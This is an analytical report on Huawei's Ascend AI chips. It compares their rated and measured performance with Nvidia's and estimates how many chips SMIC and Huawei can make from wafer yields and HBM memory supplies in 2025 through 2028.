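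DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 74 billion operations, not counting the attention step, which relates each token to earlier ones. Multiplying this figure by the measured speed in tokens per second, then dividing by the chip's 8-bit peak, gives a rough estimate of the share of that peak each chip used.

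| Stage | Chip | Tokens per second per chip | Estimated share of peak |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Prefill | 910C | 5,655 | 28% |
| Prefill | H100 | 6,288 | 24% |
| Decode | 910C | 1,943 | 10% |
| Decode | H100 | 2,172 | 8% |

The 910C reached about 90 percent of the H100's speed in both stages, more than its rated 76 percent. In decode, both chips left at least nine-tenths of their arithmetic capacity unused, so TPP is a poor predictor of decode speed. The chips' memory bandwidths differ by less than 5 percent, which helps explain the close result.

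This is good evidence that a well-tuned 910C can use its rated throughput, but it probably makes the chip look better than it is. Huawei tuned its software for one model and took the Nvidia figures from other people's tests. The decode tests used different batch sizes, 96 for the 910C and 128 for the H100, and both assumed that 70 percent of the model's advance guesses at the next token would be right. The 910C reached 84 percent of DeepSeek's best published decode result on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. It reached 85 percent in prefill, but only in a projection that assumes work is perfectly balanced across the chips.

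Software alone can also change the Nvidia baseline substantially. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis tests in which one inference program delivered 1,920 tokens per second per chip on an Nvidia GB300 rack and another delivered 9,228 on the same hardware. A measured performance ratio between two chips therefore depends partly on the software each one ran and the date of the test.

The choice of peak rating can create an apparent advantage, as a test of the older 910B shows. *NeutronSparse* (2026), a paper about software for multiplying matrices that are mostly zeros, found that the 910B delivered 1.64 times as much performance per rated TFLOPS as an H100 running Nvidia's standard library. But the paper rated the H100 at 1,600 TFLOPS, which looks like a sparse figure for a slower version of the chip. With the usual dense peak of 989 TFLOPS, the ratio falls to 1.01.

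The 910B in that test ran at about 29 percent of the H100's speed, almost exactly the ratio of 280 to 989 TFLOPS. The match may be partly luck, because this kind of calculation depends heavily on memory, and the 910B had 90 percent of the memory bandwidth that *NeutronSparse* lists for its H100. The 910B was also running specialized new software.

### Training and software

Training is a harder test, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. The usual measure is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak throughput that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Huawei trained its Pangu models on Ascend chips and reported an MFU above 50 percent for a conventional model on 8,192 chips and roughly 30 percent for a mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 chips. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, so the chips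 have to exchange more data.

Larger clusters lose a larger share of their rated throughput. 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*, reports Huawei's claim that its UnifiedBus network raises MFU from 20 to 35 percent in a cluster of 100,000 chips. This would give customers 75 percent more useful computing power with no change in any chip's TPP. The figures come from a product launch, with no model or precision specified. Even at 35 percent, almost two-thirds of the rated throughput is unused.

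Huawei's successes with Pangu show that large training runs on Ascend are possible when its own engineers design the model and the software together. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. This shows that a customer may be unable to use the chips' rated throughput, but not that the chips fall short of it, because the failure could have come from the software, the network or unreliable hardware.

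DeepSeek has had much more success running finished models on Ascend than training them. Its later V4 model can run on Huawei chips, but this does not show that DeepSeek could have trained it on them. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects many Chinese developers to begin training on 950DT systems in 2027, so developers have little experience yet with the newer chips.

CANN is the software layer between AI programs and Ascend chips, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes moving existing programs to Ascend as "almost friction-free". But *MindVL* (2025), a paper on using Ascend chips to train models that handle both images and text, found that simply adapting CUDA-based training software brought high costs and lost performance, so its developers built a separate training framework. The paper also lists hardware problems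 that TPP doesn't measure, such as 64 GB of memory per card and a 64 GB/s connection between cards.

CANN could improve quickly. Huawei promised to open most of CANN's source code by the end of 2025. Epoch AI argues that a shortage of computing power also gives Chinese developers a strong reason to find and fix CANN's weaknesses. For now, Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA and notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

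### What a 384-chip system can make up for

To compensate for weaker chips, Huawei connects more of them. Xu expects mainland China to lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time, and says it must therefore get its computing power from the manufacturing processes it has. Huawei builds SuperPoDs, its name for groups of chips linked tightly enough to work as one computer. The CloudMatrix384 is a cloud service based on the first SuperPoD.

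The Huawei system's combined FP16 peak of 289 PFLOPS is about 1.8 times that of a rack of 72 Nvidia B300s, and it has 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. However, it needs more than five times as many chips, and its compute advantage disappears at low precision, where the Nvidia rack reaches 972 PFLOPS at FP4 and the Huawei system reaches 578 at INT8.

The network is the strongest part of the CloudMatrix384's design. Each chip can send about 400 GB/s to any of the other 383. In Nvidia's Blackwell racks, each chip can send 900 GB/s, but only to the other 71 in its rack, and Epoch AI puts the rate beyond the rack at 100 GB/s. A job that needs a few hundred chips can therefore hit a network bottleneck on Nvidia's hardware that it would avoid on Huawei's.

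Mixture-of-experts models benefit most. Huawei spread DeepSeek-R1 across 320 dies so that each die held one expert. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* also gives indirect evidence that the network worked well. Overlapping communication with computation sped up decode by only 6 to 9 percent, compared with the 35 percent that SGLang's developers reported on the H100. Huawei says the speedup was smaller because its chips already spent less time waiting for data.

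These results may not carry over to bigger systems. The 950DT's design allows 8,192 chips, but Epoch AI says Huawei can't give every pair of them a full-speed connection. Data between distant chips passes through several shared stages, so speed depends on how well the software keeps heavy traffic local. Huawei advertises 2 TB/s per chip, which probably counts both directions. This is the rate at which a chip can feed data into the network. Huawei hasn't published the rate between two halves of the system, which would be a better guide to performance on large jobs.

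Huawei has not shown the full system in public either. According to Tom's Hardware, the version it displayed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, and Huawei's website did not list the 8,192-chip configuration. Huawei had deployed more than 300 of the older 910C systems by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Wallstreetcn attributes the 1,000 systems to the 950 instead, but City News Service and 李 agree with TechNode.

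Connecting more chips makes the power problem worse. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that the CloudMatrix384 draws about four times as much power as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack, and more than twice as much per unit of peak throughput. Some of that power goes to the optical links between racks. According to Wallstreetcn, Huawei says 5,500 new optical units will replace 48,000 conventional modules in the 960 system and save more than 550 kilowatts. A buyer may accept the extra consumption where electricity is cheap and Nvidia chips are unavailable. The buyer also has to maintain thousands more chips, links and switches, any of which can fail and interrupt a training run.

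## Estimating how many Ascend chips are made

Analysts estimate Huawei's output of Ascend chips mostly from its supplies of silicon and memory. Some dies on each wafer don't work, and some packages fail after the dies and memory are joined. The share that works at each stage is the yield, and the scarcest input sets the total:

Finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

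A 910C needs two compute dies and eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM, while a 910B needs one die and four stacks. Suppose Huawei has four million working dies and eight million stacks, and 80 percent of packages work. It can then make 800,000 working 910Cs before it runs out of HBM, with half of its dies left over. An estimate based on dies alone would be twice as high.

Outsiders can open a chip, measure the area of its dies and identify who made its parts. They have to estimate wafer volumes, yields and memory stocks from anonymous sources, company revenues and assumptions.

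### From wafers to working dies

Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organization in Washington, that SMIC could make about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers in early 2025 and was aiming for 50,000 by the end of the year (*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*). In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometers and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and call this conservative. Phone processors and SMIC's other customers' chips also use these wafers, and any figure for Ascend's share is a guess.

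The number of dies per wafer is much more certain, because it can be calculated from the die's area. CSIS estimates that about 80 of the 910B's dies fit on a 300-millimeter wafer, and a standard formula that allows for incomplete dies at the edge also gives 80. For the 950, whose compute dies are each an estimated 400 square millimeters, the same formula gives 143.

If defects land at random and any one of them ruins a die, the yield falls exponentially as the area grows:

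Yield = e^(−defects per square centimeter × area in square centimeters)

Epoch AI applies this reasoning to the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor with an area of 137 square millimeters. It assumes a yield of 70 percent, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimeter. The same defect density gives these results for larger dies:

| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
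|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 compute die | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910B or 910C compute die | 666 | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Die near the maximum printable size | 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 |

The results depend heavily on the 70 percent starting yield. CSIS puts SMIC's yield on Huawei's phone processors between 50 and 70 percent. Starting from 50 percent, the formula gives a yield of only about 3 percent for the 910B's die. The formula also tends to underestimate yields for large dies, because real defects often cluster, and several defects on one die ruin no more silicon than one does.

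### How Huawei can rescue faulty dies

If a defect falls in an AI core, Huawei can switch off that core and sell the chip as a model with fewer active cores.

To estimate roughly how much this could help, suppose the 910B's die has 25 cores that take up 40 percent of its area, the same share as in the first 910, and that a defect anywhere else ruins the die. At the defect density above, 18 percent of dies would have all 25 cores working, 30 percent at least 24, and 35 percent at least 20. Tolerating one or two bad cores brings nearly all of the gain, because the remaining failures come from defects outside the cores. The true gain may be larger, because the 910B has a lot of on-chip memory, and designers usually build in spare rows to replace faulty ones.

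A yield figure for an Ascend die therefore means little without the minimum number of working cores. Requiring 24 cores instead of 25 lowers each chip's peak throughput by 4 percent but, in this example, gives 70 percent more usable dies.

CSIS says there is little demand for Huawei's degraded chips, but Huawei has sold 910B models with only 20 active cores, and it lists the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28. Some of these chips may contain dies whose faulty cores were switched off. Huawei may also switch off working cores to fill orders for cheaper models, so the range of models on sale doesn't show how many dies had faults.

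### Computing power per wafer

Despite the 950's lower TPP, its smaller dies could give Huawei more total TPP from each wafer than the 910C's. With two compute dies per chip and the yields in the table above, before any packaging losses, the comparison is:

| | 910C | 950, 28 cores | 950DT, 36 cores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chips per wafer | 7.1 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| TPP per chip | 12,032 | 6,800 | 8,752 |
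| TPP per wafer | 85,000 | 172,000 | 221,000 |

A wafer made into 950s provides 2.0 to 2.6 times as much TPP as one made into 910Cs. For the 28-core version of the 950, almost all of this advantage comes from yield. If every die worked, a wafer would provide about 481,000 TPP as 910Cs and 486,000 as 28-core 950s.

The calculation assumes that SMIC makes both dies with the same defect density, which is doubtful because the 950 uses the newer N+3 process. However, N+3's defect density would have to be about two-thirds higher to cancel the 28-core version's lead. The calculation also uses an estimated area for the 950's dies, assumes that both packages fail equally often, and leaves out any wafers needed for separate I/O dies.

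Counting only flawless dies is also unrealistic, because Huawei sells both chips with some cores switched off. If a 910C die needs 24 of its 25 cores to work and a 950 die needs 14 of 18, the totals rise to about 145,000 TPP per wafer for the 910C and 260,000 for the 950, which is still 1.8 times as much. This again assumes that cores cover 40 percent of each die.

This supports Epoch AI's view that Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield, and it means total output can rise while the rating of the best chip falls. But shrinking the dies helps only if wafers are the scarcest input. When memory is scarcer, Huawei needs the most computing power per gigabyte. The 910C has 94 TPP per gigabyte of HBM, compared with 71 for a 28-core 950DT with 96 gigabytes.

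### Reported SMIC yields

The 18 percent yield calculated for the 910B's die is close to the 20 percent that CSIS reported in early 2025. CSIS's source said that about 16 of the 80 dies on a wafer had no defects that reduced performance. On February 24, 2025, the Financial Times cited two people who put the yield of SMIC's AI chips at about 40 percent. CSIS's industry sources rejected that figure, and CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that worked with reduced performance.

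This explanation is plausible because the calculation for disabled cores gives a yield of 18 percent for perfect dies and 35 percent for dies with at least 20 working cores. Both reports could then describe the same wafers. Alternatively, SMIC may have improved and CSIS's sources may have been out of date. This can't be ruled out, because all the sources are anonymous and neither side published test data.

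For comparison, CSIS puts the defect-free yield of Nvidia's chips at about 41.5 percent when Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7-nanometer process in 2020. The 910B's die is smaller than the A100's, so its yield would be about 49 percent at the same defect density. A yield of 20 percent means SMIC had a little over twice as many defects per square centimeter as TSMC had five years earlier.

These yields are for the 910B's die and date from early 2025. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues still called SMIC's 7-nanometer yields poor but expected them to improve. Applying the 20 percent yield to the 950 would mean using an old figure for a die of a different size, made on a different process.

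Even at a 20 percent yield, SMIC in theory had enough capacity to make many Ascend chips. CSIS calculates that 50,000 wafers a month would provide 800,000 fully working dies, enough for 400,000 910Cs. According to its sources, about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging at the time, which would leave 300,000 a month. CSIS thinks SMIC was unlikely to give all of its 7-nanometer capacity to Ascend.

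Patel and colleagues make an even larger claim, that at most 20,000 wafers a month could provide millions of Ascend dies per month. That is impossible with this die, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies, including faulty ones. The claim would make sense if it meant millions per year, since a 20 percent yield would give about 3.8 million working dies a year.

### The stock of dies from TSMC

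Until at least 2025, Huawei could use Ascend dies from TSMC as well as SMIC. Despite the US restrictions, it obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues, and could use them in either the 910B or the 910C. Government officials told CSIS the number was more than 2 million. After packaging losses of 25 percent, 2 million dies would make 750,000 910Cs and 2.9 million would make about 1.09 million. Both sources treat the dies as usable, but neither reports how many passed testing.

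The larger stock could have supplied every Ascend chip that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If the rest were all 910Bs, these chips contain about 2 million dies. If 20 percent of packages failed, Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million dies.

This makes Huawei's shipments in those two years weak evidence of how many large dies SMIC could make, but it doesn't prove that SMIC's dies went unused. Patel and colleagues count chips with dies from both foundries, and in September 2025 they expected the TSMC stock to run out within nine months. At a 20 percent die yield and a 75 percent packaging yield, SMIC would have needed about half of its early-2025 capacity of 20,000 wafers a month to supply the 2025 chips alone. Patel and colleagues say Ascend received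 a relatively low share of SMIC's capacity.

Physical evidence also supports this. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, the two South Korean companies that dominate the HBM market. A teardown can show who made the parts in the chips opened, but estimating what share of all 910Cs contain those parts would require opening many chips from different production dates.

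### The stock of foreign memory

The United States announced controls on sales of advanced HBM to China on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues say Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them between those dates. Including other suppliers and routes, they count 13 million stacks, which they calculate is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if every stack goes to Huawei and no package fails.

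Epoch AI uses the same 13 million stacks to estimate what Huawei still had at the start of 2026:

1. It assumes that Huawei received 80 percent, or 10.4 million stacks.
2. It estimates that Huawei made 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. At four and eight stacks each, they contain 6.08 million stacks.
3. If only 80 percent of packages worked, making these chips used up 7.6 million stacks.
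4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough to begin 350,000 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work.

The result is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions because it is the difference between two much larger numbers. If Huawei received 70 percent of the stacks, it would have enough left for 150,000 910Cs. If it received 90 percent, it would have enough left for 410,000. With CSIS's packaging yield of 75 percent, the result falls from 280,000 to 215,000.

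The date from which chips are subtracted affects the estimate even more. Epoch AI says that Huawei acquired the stock in the last few months of 2024, so it subtracts only chips made since then. Patel and colleagues describe the 13 million stacks as everything China had procured, which may include stacks that Huawei used earlier that year. Subtracting the stacks used in all the chips they estimate were shipped in 2024 and 2025, with the 2024 chips treated as 910Bs, would leave enough stacks for fewer than 60,000 910Cs.

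Huawei also obtained smuggled memory. Epoch AI estimates the amount from the revenues of CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors accused of supplying HBM to China. It counts revenue above the normal level as sales of smuggled memory and converts it to gigabytes at $15 each. It estimates that using smuggled memory in 2025 left enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs, which raises the total for 2026 to 430,000.

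Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative. One source of uncertainty is the assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. A September 2026 Reuters article in Mint, *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, reports that HBM on China's gray market typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay. If smugglers charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory. The estimate also misses any smuggling by companies that don't publish their revenues.

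### Why estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four

The table shows estimates of Huawei's output in 2025. IDC's count includes all of the Huawei AI chips it tracks.

| Source | Estimate | What it appears to count |
|---|---:|---|
| US Commerce Department, reported by McGuire | 200,000 | AI chips that China would make |
| Press sources, reported by McGuire | 300,000–400,000 | Chips that Huawei planned to make |
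| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Ascend chips produced |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Ascend chips shipped, mostly 910Cs |
| IDC | 812,000 | Huawei AI chips shipped |

McGuire describes the Commerce Department's June 2025 figure as covering all of China, whereas Patel and colleagues discuss a reported 200,000 Ascend chips and call that number significantly inaccurate. The department's figure could be consistent with the higher estimates if officials counted only the dies SMIC could supply and left out those from TSMC. To make dies for 200,000 910Cs, SMIC would have needed about 2,800 wafers a month, or 14 percent of its early-2025 capacity. This explanation is plausible, but McGuire doesn't say in the summary what the department counted.

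A total of 200,000 finished Ascend chips is hard to reconcile with the memory evidence. That many 910Cs would use about 2 million HBM stacks, including those lost in packaging, so Huawei would have begun 2026 with most of its stock unused. Chinese chipmakers would then have had less reason to pay several times the normal price for HBM later that year.

McGuire's account of the SemiAnalysis estimate also differs from the firm's article. He writes that SemiAnalysis expected up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because of the memory shortage. In their September 2025 article, Patel and colleagues put that year's shipments at 805,000. They estimate that in 2026 Huawei could make 250,000 to 300,000 of its 910C chips with memory from CXMT, China's largest manufacturer of DRAM, the ordinary computer memory from which HBM is built. McGuire appears to have assigned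 the 2026 figure to 2025, unless he relied on a different SemiAnalysis publication.

The figure of 1.5 million dies is easier to trace. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce "1M 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs" in 2025. They also write that Huawei could have made only 1.175 million chips that year if it had enough memory for all of its dies. These statements are consistent only if the first is a count of dies, as McGuire assumes, even though it reads like a count of finished chips. In that case, a million dies for 910Cs would make at most 500,000 chips.

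The mistake affects how cautious McGuire's scenarios are. His main scenario has 400,000 910Cs in 2025. His high scenario has 800,000, which he describes as twice the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published a total close to 800,000 three months earlier. Their total includes about 152,000 chips other than 910Cs, so McGuire's high scenario still has more 910Cs than their estimate.

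About 800,000 chips seems the best-supported figure. The three sources for it are not fully independent, since Epoch AI based its memory calculation on the same 13 million stacks that SemiAnalysis reported. The SemiAnalysis figure was also partly a forecast, made with almost four months of the year left. IDC's shipment count offers some separate support, although it may include Huawei chips outside the 910 family.

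### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascend chips, based on where Huawei could get memory for each model:

| Model | Chips | Source of memory |
|---|---:|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Memory other than HBM, possibly from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM left from the stockpile, partly because Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese manufacturer, XMC |
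| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report, cited by Epoch AI, that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. But half of the total comes from a reported Huawei plan to ship 750,000 of its 950PR chips, so the match is partly between two accounts of the company's plans.

The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM rests on a longer chain of assumptions. Epoch AI starts with SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will go from starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month in 2026, and it assigns 75 percent of the output to Huawei. It assumes CXMT reaches the 30,000 rate at the end of 2026 and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend chip. These two timing assumptions reduce the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

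Patel and colleagues had expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. Most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from the 950PR. Patel and colleagues considered slower types of memory unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference, but Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, where slow memory matters less. The forecasts are close for chips that use Chinese-made HBM, with 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in one and 240,000 950DTs in the other.

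Sources disagree about whether the 950PR uses HBM. Huawei calls the chip's memory HiBL 1.0 and describes it as its own form of HBM, and Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* also lists it as HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops, because the chip's bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows memory modules that seem too far from the compute dies for HBM.

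The memory quantities favor Epoch AI's view. At 112 gigabytes each, 750,000 950PRs need 84 million gigabytes, more than three and a half times the memory in the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM that Epoch AI counts. The prices Reuters reported in Mint are also consistent with this view. In September 2026, a 950PR card cost a little over 80,000 yuan and a 950DT card more than 250,000. Epoch AI says the two chips have the same compute die, so scarce HBM probably explains much of the price difference.

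Logic dies don't appear to limit the 2026 total. At the yields calculated earlier, and with 80 percent of packages working, SMIC would need about 4,400 wafers a month to supply the 1.07 million 950s. If the TSMC stock had run out, dies for the 910Cs would take another 6,300 wafers a month. The combined demand is less than a fifth of the 60,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to make in 2026, although they don't say how much of that capacity is for N+3.

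### Memory and 950DT shipments in late 2026

Later reports cast doubt on the figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM. In October 2026, two people told Reuters that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E (a recent generation of HBM) worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months, according to the Reuters report carried by The Standard, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Given Epoch AI's five-month lag from memory wafer to finished chip, that HBM3E would mostly reach Ascend chips in 2027.

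CXMT could have supplied an older generation, HBM3, in the meantime. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT sent HBM3 samples to Huawei, but concluded in the same article, in late November 2026, that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. XMC had been building an HBM line since early 2024, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that the line had begun production.

Speed is another problem. The 950DT gets 4 TB/s from four stacks, or 1 TB/s per stack, faster than the original HBM3 standard's 819 GB/s. One of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. Huawei may use a different interface for its proprietary memory, but it has not said who makes the memory.

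There is direct evidence that Huawei delivered some 950DTs before the end of the year. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that a 1 billion yuan computing cluster with these chips began operating in mid-November. Each card costs more than 250,000 yuan, so the cluster can hold at most about 4,000 of them, even if the entire budget went to cards. According to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026), Huawei also planned to open a cloud service based on the 950 in China on September 30 and abroad on November 30, but these dates don't indicate how many chips the service uses.

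Volume supply seems to have come later. 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*, a Taiwanese news report, says that the 950DT reached Huawei's cloud in August. But it also reports that Xu Zhijun, a rotating chairman of Huawei, said the large systems built from the chip were still in testing, with volume deliveries due at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Some companies that had ordered Ascend chips within the previous two months faced delivery dates in the second half of 2027. The long waits show that Huawei had too few chips for its customers, partly because orders surged after new US controls in November.

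If Huawei obtained no Chinese HBM for the 950DT in 2026 and replaced none of it with smuggled memory, Epoch AI's total would fall from 1.5 million to 1.26 million. The shortfall could be smaller, because Reuters' sources say Chinese chipmakers have relied increasingly on the gray market. It could be larger if the stock of older HBM was nearly exhausted when the year began, since Epoch AI's total includes 430,000 910Cs that depend on that stock.

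## From chip counts to total computing power

To estimate how much computing power a company produces, analysts multiply the number of chips of each model by that model's rating and add up the results. Epoch AI rates chips in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's peak throughput divided by that of one Nvidia H100. Its estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 works out as follows:

| Model | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
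|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 |
| 950PR and 950DT | 1,070,000 | 0.51 | 541,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or 3.9 per chip. Nvidia's total is about 26 times Huawei's because it makes almost four times as many chips and its average chip has 6.6 times the throughput.

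### How H100-equivalents differ from TPP

Epoch AI describes its ratings as TPP relative to the H100 but calculates them differently from BIS. It divides each chip's dense FP8 throughput by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS. The 910C has no native FP8, so Epoch AI divides that chip's FP16 throughput by the H100's 989 TFLOPS. The 910C's rating of 0.79 implies about 780 TFLOPS. With the better-supported figure of 752 TFLOPS, the chip would be rated 0.76 and Huawei's total would fall to about 867,000 H100 equivalents.

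BIS uses each chip's highest TPP. Doing the same here would raise Nvidia's total, because a B300 equals 2.3 H100s by FP8 throughput but 3.4 by TPP. Huawei's total would not change under Epoch AI's ratings.

Epoch AI says Nvidia's 2026 chips are mainly B300s and Rubins. An average of 3.9 H100-equivalents per chip corresponds to about three B300s for every Rubin. With that mix, Nvidia's output measured by TPP would equal about 28 million H100s, and Huawei's share would be 3.1 percent.

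### McGuire's two scenarios

McGuire made a similar calculation in December 2025, using TPP. He assumed that Nvidia would increase production by 50 percent a year, and that each new Nvidia chip would make up 20 percent of production in its first year and 80 percent in its second. For Huawei he used a median case and a high case with twice as many chips:

| Year | Nvidia chips | Huawei, median case | Huawei, high case | Huawei's share, high case |
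|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| 2025 | 4.5 million | 400,000 910Cs | 800,000 910Cs | About 5% |
| 2026 | 6.75 million | 500,000 910Cs and 500,000 950s | 1 million of each | About 4% |
| 2027 | 10.125 million | 2 million 950s | 4 million 950s | About 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's share starts at under 3 percent and falls to 1 percent by 2027. For the high case in 2026, McGuire writes 4 percent in two places and 5 percent in another. His assumptions support 4 percent. Huawei's two million chips would have a combined TPP of about 20 billion, and Nvidia's would have roughly 475 to 510 billion if a Rubin has a TPP of 136,000, as his other ratios suggest.

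The high case is more realistic for 2025, since Epoch AI also counts 800,000 chips. It doubles Huawei's share from about 2.5 to 5 percent and cuts Nvidia's lead from about 40-fold to 20-fold, which is still far too large for any plausible error in the count to close. The real share was probably a little under 5 percent, because some of Huawei's 2025 chips were weaker 910Bs.

For 2026, Epoch AI's mix of chips has a combined TPP of about 14 billion, between McGuire's median case of 10 billion and his high case of 20 billion. The two analyses agree fairly well on the total, although they differ on Nvidia's volume and how to rate its chips.

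Both leave out other chipmakers. McGuire thinks including them would widen the US lead, and estimates that Google's chips alone had 34 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025. But other Chinese makers would also add somewhere between 18 and 60 percent to Huawei's total for that year, so the two omissions may largely cancel out.

McGuire also compares numbers of systems. In his high case, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix384s and about 600 of the 8,192-chip SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia builds almost 300,000 racks. Counting systems makes the gap look larger than it is, because each of those SuperPoDs holds 114 times as many chips as a 72-chip rack.

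### Changing one input at a time

The table below starts from Epoch AI's 2026 estimate and changes one input in each row. Calculations that depend on Nvidia's mix of chips use an assumed ratio of three B300s to one Rubin.

| Change | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---:|
| None (Epoch AI's estimate) | 3.8% |
| Legal TPP instead of FP8 throughput | 3.1% |
| FP4 throughput, with INT8 for the 910C | 2.5% |
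| FP16 throughput | 4.9–5.7% |
| All 950s rated as the 28-core version | 3.4% |
| All 1.5 million chips are 950s | 3.3% |
| All 1.5 million chips are 910Cs | 5.1% |
| Twice as many chips | 7.7% |
| Only chips with Chinese-made HBM | 0.5% |
| Chips with Chinese-made HBM, plus the 950PRs | 2.2% |
| Memory bandwidth instead of throughput | 5.7% |

The choice of numerical precision changes the result by a factor of about two, and Huawei looks best at FP16 and worst at FP4. The mix of chips matters less, and so does the difference between the 950's roadmap rating and the ratings of the chips Huawei sells.

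The number of chips directly affects total computing power, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the overall comparison with Nvidia. At the average rating in Epoch AI's mix, Huawei would need about 39 million chips to equal Nvidia's 2026 output. Even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, Epoch AI puts Huawei's share no higher than 6 percent. For 2027, McGuire says that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production would still leave it below half of Nvidia's total. His figures support this, since 80 million 950s would have a combined TPP of 640 billion, about 40 percent of what he expects from Nvidia.

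If logic dies were the only limit, the total would be much higher. According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all of its advanced capacity for them. At the yield estimated earlier for the 950, 60,000 wafers a month would provide about 36 million working dies a year, enough for 18 million chips, though Huawei has nowhere near enough memory for that many. Before packaging losses, those chips would have about 40 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026.

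The estimate therefore depends most on where Huawei gets its memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would fall to 240,000 chips, and Huawei's share would fall to about a seventh of the central estimate. In this case, Epoch AI expects the share to stay around 1 percent through 2028, when Huawei would produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

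That 1 percent is only part of what China could make without foreign memory, because it excludes the 750,000 950PRs, whose slower memory could also come from Chinese suppliers. Including them gives the 2.2 percent in the table.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on throughput, but not by enough to change the conclusion. For the same HBM-only case, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total bandwidth at 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028. The 5.7 percent in the table is higher because it covers all 1.5 million chips.

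The choice of chip model could matter more in 2027. Before Huawei moved up the launch of the 960DT, McGuire assumed that the company would make only 950s that year. If half of the four million chips in McGuire's high case were 960DTs that met their target TPP of 16,000, Huawei's share would rise from 2 to 3 percent. This assumes that Huawei can get enough memory to make the same number of chips.

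### When the chip becomes the limit

Epoch AI divides the gap in the HBM-only case into two factors, the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
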